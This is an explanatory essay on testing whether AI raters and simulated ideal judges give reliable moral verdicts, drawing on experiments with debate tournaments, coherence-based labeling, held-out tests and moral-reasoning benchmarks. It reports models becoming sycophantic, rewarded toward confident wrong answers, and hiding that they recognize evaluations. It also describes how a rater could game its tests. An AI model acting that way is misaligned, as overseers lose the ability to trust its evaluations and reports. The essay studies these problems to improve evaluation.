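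The favorable response may have been more effective because people like to hear that they were right. But Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, found a similar effect with trolley dilemmas, where participants had nothing to defend. Their judgments shifted toward ChatGPT's advice whether it favored or opposed sacrificing one person to save five. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites the experiment as evidence that people may not be aware of such influence. Asking participants whether the system persuaded them therefore can't replace the control.

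The moral graph needs the same check. GPT-4 wrote the graph's stories to make each move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A second group could read stories in which the characters move in the opposite direction. If most readers think those characters became wiser too, the graph's arrows reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

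### Idealizing in small steps

People may be unable to assess an ideal judge's reasoning but may still recognize someone slightly better placed to judge than they are. One proposal therefore starts with ordinary people as the judges and improves them gradually. They approve a small change to themselves, such as correcting a factual error or taking a week longer to think. The improved judges then decide on the next change, and the process repeats. Nobody has to describe the final judge in advance or accept a startling verdict all at once.

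Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar for AI systems more capable than humans. Such a system could add values and arrows to a moral graph, and humans would check them directly or with help from weaker systems they can check. Their participants often endorsed values that others had judged wiser than their own, which suggests that people can recognize an improvement they did not think of. However, this is evidence about only one step of improvement, and the proposal may need many steps.

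The first steps in idealizing a moral judge are the easiest to defend, since hardly anyone thinks that being tired, hurried or misinformed improves moral judgment. Later steps go beyond correcting such flaws, because they require deciding how much loyalty should count against impartiality, or which of a person's conflicting desires should prevail.

Even a small risk at each step adds up. If judges have a 2% chance of approving a bad change each time, the chance that all of 50 changes are good is

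0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

A bad change need not be permanent, because later judges may notice and reverse it. If a sound chain goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a chain that has gone wrong recovers with probability c, the long-run chance that it is in error is

e / (e + c)

With e = 2% and c = 10%, this is 17%. It rises to 67% if the chance of recovery is only 1%, and if judges never recover, every chain eventually goes wrong.

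The chance of recovery matters because a bad change can damage the judge's ability to notice that the change was bad. Suppose one step makes the judge a little less attached to family traditions, on the grounds that they cloud its judgment. The next judge has less reason to value such attachments, so it approves a further reduction. After 20 steps, the judge may see a family meal only as a source of nutrition. Each judge approved of its successor, but the people who began the process might be appalled by the result.

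Faults present from the start are even harder to catch. In a chain that began among Ben-Moshe's slaveholders, each judge might be calmer and better informed than the last but still ignore enslaved people. Each judge is also a near-copy of the one before, so 50 approvals are far from 50 independent opinions.

The developer can keep a copy of each simulated judge and show the latest verdicts to much earlier judges, along with the reasons for every change in between. If the earlier judges object, the developer can return to the step where they first disagreed. The developer still has to choose between veto and persuasion, but this narrows the dispute to one change that people can examine. The developer can also run several chains from the same starting point, making the changes in a different order each time, and see whether they reach the same verdicts.

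The opposite-verdict control works here too. At each step, the developer can ask one group of judges to approve giving family attachments less weight and another group to approve giving them more. If both groups say yes, their approval is no reason to make either change.

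## What happens when a rater is trained to pass the tests

A developer who has these four tests will be tempted to train the rater on them. If the rater changes its verdict when two options swap places, the developer can reward it for giving the same verdict in both orders until the problem goes away. This fixes a real defect, but it also makes the rater's consistency much weaker evidence that it judges well.

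A test is evidence only if reliable raters pass it more often than unreliable ones. Training reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the rater's judgment. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Simply retesting raters until they pass has a similar effect. In the earlier example of the short quiz, 90% of reliable raters and 45% of unreliable ones passed, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose the developer adjusts each rater that fails and tests it again, for up to five attempts, and the adjustments change its answers without improving its judgment. If the attempts are independent, an unreliable rater passes at least once with probability

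1 − 0.55⁵ = 0.95

Nearly every reliable rater passes too, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.05. A pass used to raise a 20% chance of reliability to 33%, and now raises it only to 21%. Training produces a pass faster than random adjustments do, because every step moves the rater toward one. Training can also improve the rater's judgment, in which case the pass is deserved. Two experiments on moral judgment help show when that happens.

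### Learning to win arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue well about moral questions also judges them better. They trained a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4 on dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger version of Gemma found 185 dilemmas and wrote the two conflicting duties in each as logical statements. A program then kept the 156 dilemmas in which a person could fulfill either duty but not both, so that the small model couldn't win by proposing a compromise.

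The small model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight competing arguments each time. The same model then judged the arguments in a tournament. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders on 15 aspects of argument quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the tone suits the issue. Its overall preference decided the winner.

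If the judge's preference changed when the arguments swapped places, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They then gave each argument a strength s, using a formula that leaves room for ties:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ν × e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

With ν = 1, this is the usual reward-model formula, in which one side always wins. With ν = 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie the other third. After a deduction for arguments longer than the others in their group, training made stronger arguments more likely and weaker ones less likely. The reward did not depend on whether an argument's conclusion was right.

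The researchers checked the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated for quality. For about two thirds of the pairs, it preferred the same argument whichever was shown first, and on those pairs it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 55% where people had barely preferred one argument and 93% where their preference was strongest. The judge could recognize what people consider a good argument, though this doesn't establish that good arguments lead to right verdicts.

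The researchers then tested the model on questions it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

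Only the test that swapped the options suggested that the model's judgment had greatly improved. The model still told both parties to a conflict that they were in the right almost as often as before, and it became slightly worse at understanding fables. A developer who ran only the swapping test would have missed these results.

The model's manner changed much more. The share of indirect, hedged replies to people's everyday conflicts fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. During training, "must" and "should" became much more common in its arguments, while words that give reasons or make concessions, such as "because" and "although", became rarer. The reward favored "must" and "should" more strongly than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. The change was similar under all five ethical perspectives, so the model had learned a way of speaking rather than a particular moral doctrine.

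The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question. Suppose a user asks whether it is fine to buy factory-farmed chicken, given that one purchase makes no difference. A rater could accept that doubtful premise and firmly permit the purchase, regardless of the order in which the options were presented.

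Consistency was also easy to produce without training. When the researchers showed the original model four random examples of answered questions, swapping the options changed only 4.3% of its verdicts, fewer than after the tournament. But in the test on everyday conflicts, random examples raised its acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 81.4%.

The gain in consistency also did not extend to comparing two answers, which is what a rater does when it produces labels. After training, swapping the order of two human-written arguments changed the model's preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%. When its preference was the same in both orders, it agreed with people about as often as before.

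These results come from one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the novels with invented dilemmas, and when they also trained the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A larger model might have learned more from the tournament, and so might one with a separate judge that did not change during training. Two of the measures are imperfect. The model itself classified whether its replies accepted the user's framing, and it put the share at 5.2% of the original replies, while a larger Gemma model put it at 54.3%. Both figures rose after training. Picking the moral of a fable tests whether a model understands the story's lesson, not whether that lesson is right.

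### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) aims at consistency across many questions at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it to draw out what a model has already learned from text, without using any human labels. It searches for the set of true-or-false labels that best predict one another, and the developer then trains the model on those labels. Each set receives a score:

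score = α × (sum of log P(label | its claim and all the other labels)) − contradictions

The first part is high when the model gives each label a high probability after seeing the others. For example, if it gives each of four labels a 90% probability after seeing the other three, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. At 60% each, the sum is −2.04, so the search favors the first set. The number α sets how much weight this predictability gets relative to contradictions.

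The penalty for contradictions keeps the search from labeling every claim "true". Those labels would be very predictable, but they would contradict each other, since "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty in a task about which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, the search nearly always gave every claim the same label.

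Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts by labeling a few claims at random, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the other labels best predict, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgment. They used four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had been trained only to predict text. They tested ICM on 2,024 everyday claims from the Norm Bank collection (for example, that it is polite to quit a job with no notice). ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model and more accurate than the answers of the models' chatbot versions. Training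 on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels for three of the four models.

Results varied more on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios covering several kinds of moral reasoning. ICM raised the accuracy of Mistral, the smallest model, from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

The third dataset tested whether models recognize the same rights for everyone by combining 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people. The original models made errors on about 12% of the statements on average, their chatbot versions on about 10%, and ICM on 4.1%.

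Alizadeh and colleagues scored the models on Norm Bank and ETHICS against labels supplied by people, so accuracy there means agreement with people. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of participants' views, not a standard of what is right. The ETHICS labels came from hired annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and scenarios on which they disagreed too much were discarded. ICM's success therefore shows that it can recover widely shared judgments that a model has learned but does not reliably express when asked directly. It is little evidence that ICM would be right about factory farming, where most people might be wrong. Some of these public datasets may also have been in the models' training text, a general concern about ICM that Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

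The human rights results show a more specific benefit, which is that ICM tends to remove arbitrary distinctions between groups, such as the view that women have a right to a fair trial but poor people don't. It does this because labels that follow one rule for every group are easier to predict from one another. But labels that denied the right to everyone would be just as coherent.

### When coherence brings out good judgment

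Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain how a model can improve without outside feedback. They define a coherent set of answers as one to which the model assigns high probability as a whole. Searching for such a set favors general patterns over unrelated guesses. They prove that the resulting guarantee of accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities closely match the process that produces the right answers. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the method is usually best, but it does show that the missing supervision comes from the text the model learned from.

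That text may contain the moral errors of the people who wrote it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people recognized slavery as immoral because it was inconsistent with the principle that everyone has innate rights. But a slaveholder could remove the inconsistency by denying that enslaved people had those rights. Coherence requires rejecting either slavery or the principle, but it doesn't determine which. If a developer applied ICM to a model trained only on text from a slaveholding society, the most coherent labels might well be those that mark slavery as acceptable.

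In mathematics, researchers can check what happens when a model trains on its own agreement. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, had a model answer each problem many times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. If p is the share of answers that match it, a round of training can raise that share to at most

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training follows the reward. This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by k. With k = 2, a share of 60% could grow to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

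In He and colleagues' main experiment, the small model at first improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. In another experiment, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems and rewarded confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right on only three problems. On the rest, it made the model more confident in the answer it already favored.

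A coherent set of labels can also track the wrong feature. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. ICM did no better than chance, because the models' concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. With moral questions, the labels could follow some distinction that is more prominent in the model than right and wrong.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in related methods, including one similar to ICM that needs less compute. When the task was to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly all the methods mainly sorted them by political leaning. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political value judgments as about solutions to math problems. A model labeling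 purchases as wrong or permissible might similarly sort them by which political side would object, and be just as confident.

Training a model to be coherent is therefore most likely to bring out good judgment when the model has already learned the right distinction and that distinction is more prominent than any rival. Both conditions plausibly hold when the question is whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. When the question is about factory farming, a developer would need an answer key to know whether they hold.

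Another weakness of the tournament was that it rewarded written arguments, so the model could win by sounding more authoritative. ICM's labels are only "true" or "false", so tone can't affect their score. But the two experiments are hard to compare directly, because Alizadeh and colleagues mainly measured agreement with common moral opinion, while the tournament researchers looked for sycophancy and dependence on the user's framing. A fairer comparison would train the same model both ways and give both versions the same tests, including questions on which people disagree.

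### The four tests as rewards

If a developer rewarded differently specified judges for agreeing, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to ignore the specifications. Firth's unemotional observer and the person who has reflected for a thousand years would both learn to give whichever verdict the model already favored. The judges' errors would become even more alike, and the disagreements that reveal some of those errors would disappear.

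Rewarding a rater for keeping its verdicts under counterargument would favor the dogmatist, who never changes a verdict. The revision difference, which compares responses to sound and unsound arguments, is a better target, but a rater could learn to recognize the developer's planted errors by their style. For example, if one language model wrote all the false statistics, the rater might learn that model's phrasing instead of how to check statistics. Training a rater to ignore the order of the options is safer, since the order is never a reason for a moral verdict, but the tournament shows that a rater can ignore the order and still give wrong verdicts.

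The backtest has too few cases to use as a reward, and a developer can't create more controversies from 1912 the way they can write new counterarguments. A rater can easily memorize 12 verdicts, and rewarding it for matching them reveals the outcomes. If the rater has read only old text, this would also destroy the ignorance of later opinion that made it worth testing.

Developers already reward endorsement whenever they train a model on people's ratings. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that this can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. The opposite-verdict control would help detect this problem, but not if the developer rewarded the system for doing well on it. In the earlier example, 70% of people accepted "wrong" when the system defended it, and 65% accepted "permissible" when the system defended that instead. Suppose the developer rewards the system for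 widening that gap, hoping that people will respond only to the better case. The system could do this by defending "permissible" badly. If acceptance of "permissible" then fell to 20%, the control would seem to show that people were responding to the merits.

### Keeping some tests out of training

The tournament experiment was informative because the researchers rewarded one thing and measured others. If they had also rewarded the others, good results would have been much harder to interpret.

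A developer should likewise reserve some tests that never affect training. The backtest is an obvious choice because its cases are hard to replace, and the opposite-verdict control is another because a rater can pass it by arguing badly. The developer can train the rater on swapped options and familiar kinds of planted errors, then test it on new kinds of errors planted by different writers. If it handles those well too, it has probably learned more than the developer's habits.

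Keeping the questions out of training isn't enough if the developer uses the results to choose between raters. Suppose the developer makes 20 versions of a rater and releases one that passes the short quiz. Even if all 20 are unreliable, at least one will almost certainly pass, because each has a 45% chance. The developer should choose a version using other tests and run the reserved test only once, on the final choice. The questions should also stay private, because published tests can end up in the text that later models learn from.

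Even a reserved test is harder to interpret if the rater suspects it is being tested, because the rater may judge differently when it produces real labels. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to hide such awareness better.

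## Using the tests together and adding questions with known answers

A rater that passes all four tests without training on any of them has four weak pieces of evidence in its favor. Together they can make a strong case, but only if a bad rater would rarely pass all four tests. Similarly, a partial fingerprint and a train ticket may together make a strong case against a suspect, because an innocent person would rarely match both.

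### What four passes are worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rater is reliable, which is odds of 0.25, and each test has a likelihood ratio of 2, like the short quiz. If a rater's result on one test says nothing about its results on the others once we know whether it is reliable, the ratios multiply:

0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4

If 20 of 100 raters are reliable, and reliable raters pass any one test 90% of the time while unreliable raters pass 45% of the time, then about 13 of the 20 reliable raters will pass all four tests. Only about 3 of the 80 unreliable raters will, because they have to be lucky four times. The odds that a rater who passes all four tests is reliable are therefore about 4 to 1, a chance of 80%.

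A failure counts for more than a pass. Three passes and one failure raise the chance of reliability only from 20% to 27%.

Now suppose that one shared cause explains all four passes, so that any rater that passes the first test, the short quiz, also passes the other three. Then the same 18 reliable and 36 unreliable raters that passed the quiz pass everything, so the other three tests add no information and the chance that a passing rater is reliable stays at 33%.

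A shared cause can greatly weaken the evidence from passing several tests, even if few raters have it. Suppose 8 of the 80 unreliable raters have a feature that gets them through every test, while the other 72 pass each test independently, at a rate that keeps the overall pass rate for the 80 at 45%. After four tests, about 13 reliable raters remain, along with those 8 and about 2 of the other 72, so a remaining rater has a 58% chance of being reliable. More tests of the same kind would eventually lower that chance, to 47% after ten tests, because reliable raters sometimes fail and the 8 never do.

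Present-day opinion is a cause of this kind. A language model learns it from its training text, and developers reinforce it by rewarding answers that people like. A rater that repeats present opinion tends to give the same verdict whichever ideal judge the developer describes. It can withstand most counterarguments because its training text contains the usual replies. It passes a backtest because present opinion is the standard for correct answers, and people endorse its verdicts because they already agree with them.

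Models seem to pick up the opinions of the societies whose text they learn from. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review by the Australian National University's MINT Lab, describes a study in which models trained on English text emphasized personal autonomy, while models trained on Chinese text put family and social cohesion first. A developer can use this difference by asking both kinds of model a question that divides the two societies. If they reach the same verdict, at least one of them has departed from its society's prevailing opinion.

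A backtest on a model trained only on old text also removes the shared cause. But a different model will produce the labels, so a successful backtest would support the description of the ideal judge and the method of reflection more than it would support a modern model that uses them.

### Telling reliability apart from something else

Psychologists have a standard way of checking whether tests that agree with one another measure what they are supposed to. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published it in 1959, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Suppose a school measures pupils' honesty and diligence, using both a questionnaire and teachers' ratings for each trait. If the questionnaire measures honesty, its honesty scores should match the teachers' honesty ratings, and match them better than they match the questionnaire's diligence scores. Otherwise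 the scores may mainly reflect how pupils fill in questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske therefore required that different methods agree about the same trait (convergent validity) and that scores for different traits not correlate too strongly (discriminant validity).

Passing all four tests shows convergence. The developer also needs to check that the tests aren't measuring a rival trait, and the obvious one is closeness to present opinion. To measure it, the developer could record how often each of 50 raters matches the majority in current opinion surveys, using questions that appear in none of the four tests.

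Suppose that, across the 50 raters, backtest scores and endorsement scores have a correlation of 0.6, and each also has a correlation of 0.8 with closeness to present opinion. Closeness to present opinion alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the two scores, so the observed 0.6 can be explained without assuming that both methods detect good judgment. This check is a little too harsh, because present opinion is often right and some of the correlation attributed to it may come from good judgment.

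Earlier models did badly even on convergence. MINT Lab's review describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered two questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, one about abstract values and one about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the values a model endorsed explained only 1–10% of the variation in its verdicts on cases, compared with 17–38% for people. A developer who had used only one of the questionnaires would have thought the models had stable values.

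### Which bad raters pass

Testing raters known to be bad shows more directly what the four tests miss. The table gives the expected results for five such raters if the developer runs each test in its simplest form, with a modern model and no controls.

- The dogmatist calls every disputed act wrong, whatever it reads.
- The pushover starts from present opinion but adopts the conclusion of the last argument it reads.
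- The repeater always gives the verdict that most people today would give.
- The pleaser gives the verdict it expects its listener to want.
- The near-copies are several supposedly different ideal judges, simulated by one model that ignores their descriptions.

| Known-bad rater | Agreement | Counterargument | Backtest | Endorsement | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatist | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Correcting a fact on which its verdict depends |
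| Pushover | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Arguing both sides and changing the order |
| Repeater of present opinion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | A backtest on a model trained only on old text |
| Pleaser | Pass | Fails if the listener objects | Pass | Pass | Changing what the listener claims to believe |
| Near-copies | Pass | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Adding a judge whose description should make it disagree |

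The agreement test catches none of the five raters. The controls from earlier sections do better, and the revision difference, for instance, catches both the dogmatist and the pushover. But the repeater passes every test. These are predictions, so a developer should build the raters and run the tests on them.

Doing so also measures how strong the combined evidence from the four tests is, without assuming that they are independent. Suppose the developer builds 40 known-bad raters, eight of each kind, and only the eight repeaters pass all four tests. That is a 20% pass rate, so the likelihood ratio for passing all four is at most 1/0.2 = 5, and passing can raise a 20% chance that a rater is reliable to at most 56%. If repeaters make up half of the unreliable raters that developers produce in practice, the ratio is at most 2 and the chance at most 33%. The developer therefore also needs a rough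 estimate of how common each flaw is. Even if all 40 raters failed at least one test, up to about 7% of such raters might still pass all four, because 40 is a small sample.

### Marking the parts that have answers

People who disagree about whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken can still agree on smaller questions. If a long message mentions once that the hens never go outdoors, a rater should notice. It should not infer that the purchase is permissible just because it is legal, and its verdict should not depend on the color of the shopping bag. A developer can grade the rater on all three points without deciding whether the purchase is wrong.

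Research on models' moral judgment has mostly graded the verdicts instead. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 (75%) compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgment of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 (15%) assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds even if they didn't match a particular answer. And 66 (96%) used fixed cases, which later models may have seen in training.

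Snoswell and colleagues argue that a group's judgments can't simply be turned into an answer key. Different ways of combining them give different results, and the combined judgments can contradict one another. In this example, everyone agrees that buying the chicken is wrong if, and only if, both of the other claims are true:

| | The hens' suffering matters | One purchase adds to it | Buying is wrong |
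|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both claims and rejects what follows from them. A rater trained to match the majority on all three questions would learn to give contradictory answers.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is a reasonable agent. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should have adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. The weakness of this test is that someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and in a slaveholding society those would have included approval of slavery.

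The requirement for adequate reasons is easier to test, but none of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones behind its verdict. A developer can check this by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the model's stated reason is the hens' cages but its verdict changes only when the shopper's nationality is changed, the cages were not the real reason.

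A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, sets out a roadmap for tests of this kind. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of one co-author's university, explains its main distinction. Moral performance is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. The roadmap identifies three problems:

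1. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. It has read the standard test questions along with the commentary on them, and it is good at guessing what people want to hear.
2. Morality has many dimensions, and what matters depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.
3. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so one set of answers may not suit everyone. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

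They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests are meant to expose imitation by using questions that can't have been in the model's training data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that matches familiar patterns might condemn the arrangement as incest without considering whether the usual objections to incest apply.

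Confirmatory tests look for positive signs of competence. A developer can write one scenario with many replaceable details, some morally relevant and others not, and check whether the verdict changes only when the relevant ones change. The developer should also present each version in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

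Questions with known answers are most useful for catching imitation and irrelevant influences. They help less with pluralism, because people have to agree that a detail is relevant before anyone can grade how the judge responds to it. It is easier to agree that hens' capacity to feel pain is relevant than to agree on whether it matters that a recipe came from the cook's grandmother.

### Noticing what matters

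In 2025 researchers still had reason to doubt that models could pick out morally relevant facts for themselves. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) splits moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognizing what further information would help. The researchers had six models and a group of laypeople analyze 12 published scenarios. Then 590 assessors compared the analyses in pairs without being told which were written by humans.

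On these tidy scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any skill. The results suggest that an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's list of relevant features to a person's about 58% of the time. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. By the same calculation, an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to a person's about 41% of the time on the new scenarios, down from about 53% on the tidy ones.

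Newer models have largely overcome this problem. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a follow-up in which Lazar's group had models identify the relevant facts in 1,000 generated cases. When the group added irrelevant details, distracting passages or a surrounding chat transcript, the models still picked out much the same facts. Lazar says the skill "basically seems solved" for short written cases, where models now do better than people, including philosophers.

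Lazar's group also ran a very small model with half a billion parameters, and the added material threw it off completely. Like a known-bad rater, this model shows that a model can fail the test. But the test compares a model's list with the one it made before the distractions, so a rater that overlooks the hens both times would still do well. To catch this, the developer needs a list of relevant facts from people with opposed views. The rater should mention every fact that all of them consider important.

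### Reasoning from premises to verdicts

Testing whether a rater can follow a moral argument is harder than it sounds. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three major ethical theories. Models saw either the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or the conclusion and had to supply the premises. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of a model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that it finds):

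F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an argument has three premises and a model lists all three plus three wrong ones, the model's precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. A perfect answer scores 1 on all three measures.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but much of the shortfall came from the format rather than from bad reasoning. Models listed too many claims, or lost all credit for splitting one correct claim into two. When Kierans and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Five newer models scored 0.65–0.68 when each used the format that suited it best.

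When models had to find a conclusion, removing the source passage hardly lowered their scores and often raised them, so they probably already knew these famous arguments. Nobody has measured how well people do on the test, so it is hard to say whether 0.66 is a good score. A developer who wants to test reasoning should write new arguments and have careful people answer the same questions.

Another test is whether a rater's judgments are consistent with each other. Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in which some good or bad feature gradually increased. Models chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, and their preferences should have moved steadily in one direction along the ladder. For example, if a rater thinks that confining ten hens is worse than breaking a promise, but that confining a hundred is less bad than breaking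 it, the rater has made a mistake regardless of how much hens matter.

The best models kept the order intact 70–80% of the time, compared with 10% for a base model trained only to predict text. When the models compared the versions directly, they matched the right order about 97% of the time, but they didn't always follow it in other comparisons. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because 20 choices give only a rough estimate of a preference.

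### Grading whole explanations

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades the reasoning in a complete answer. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A model might gain points for mentioning a particular person's interests, or lose points for recommending something illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3 by importance, and another language model decides which criteria an answer meets.

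On the benchmark, the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other logically. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, but the models' individual scores average to the higher ones.)

The low scores are partly due to the criteria. When Lazar's group gave models the same instructions the experts had received and had them write criteria themselves, the models scored as high as 89%. Scores on the original task also improved significantly once the group removed ambiguities from the experts' criteria. Lazar also points out that nobody had measured how well people would do. He concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable", and that the harder problem is making judgments about different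 cases fit together.

The most useful part of *MOREBENCH* for a developer is a check on the criteria. Experts wrote good explanations for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. A fair test of reasoning should score good explanations similarly whichever conclusion they support. A high score is therefore evidence of careful reasoning but, by design, almost no evidence that the conclusion is right.

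### Judging research without quick answers

AI safety researchers have a similar problem. They have to choose between proposals long before anyone knows which would work, and some of the research concerns risks from systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make these choices as experienced researchers do.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and ten researchers score them. At first, the researchers' preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. This figure measures agreement between researchers from different pairs, so it can't simply reflect partners persuading each other.

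Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the scores of two proposals differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

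Models' judgments also depended on things that should not have mattered. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected most directly.

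A developer can get better human labels on moral questions by having people discuss them first and using only the judgments they are confident in. But this method gets its high agreement by discarding the pairs on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. Applied to moral questions, it would keep the easy ones and probably discard factory farming. In safety research, someone can also eventually carry out some of the proposals and check the results, but no experiment will show whether the chicken should have counted for more.

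The results also give reason not to infer good judgment from general ability. *MOREBENCH* found no clear relationship between its scores and models' scores in mathematics or programming, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### From the parts to the verdict

A simulated judge can do well on the parts and still reach a bad verdict, because a careful reasoner can start from the wrong values. For factory farming, the parts don't cover the question that most divides people, which is how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a family's dinner.

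But a reliable rater only has to be right more often than the people it would replace, and for that the parts may matter a great deal. Suppose a sound verdict requires noticing the relevant facts, reasoning validly and giving each consideration the right weight. In this invented example, the steps are independent:

| | Notices the facts | Reasons validly | Gets the weights right | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
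| Hurried human rater | 80% | 80% | 60% | 38% |
| Simulated rater, equally good at weights | 98% | 95% | 60% | 56% |
| Simulated rater, worse at weights | 98% | 95% | 40% | 37% |

The simulated rater stays ahead as long as it gets the weights right at least 41% of the time. Known-answer questions can fill in the first two columns for both people and models. Because nobody can fill in the third, the case for the rater depends on assuming that its weights are not much worse than people's.

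That assumption is more plausible for some questions than others. If the weights come from human writing, they are probably about as good as ordinary people's on everyday matters such as broken promises. Lazar's group also found that models' preferences were more coherent on subjects close to those their developers covered in training. The group has not yet tested why, but a rater that does well on familiar questions may do worse on unusual ones, where people most want its help.

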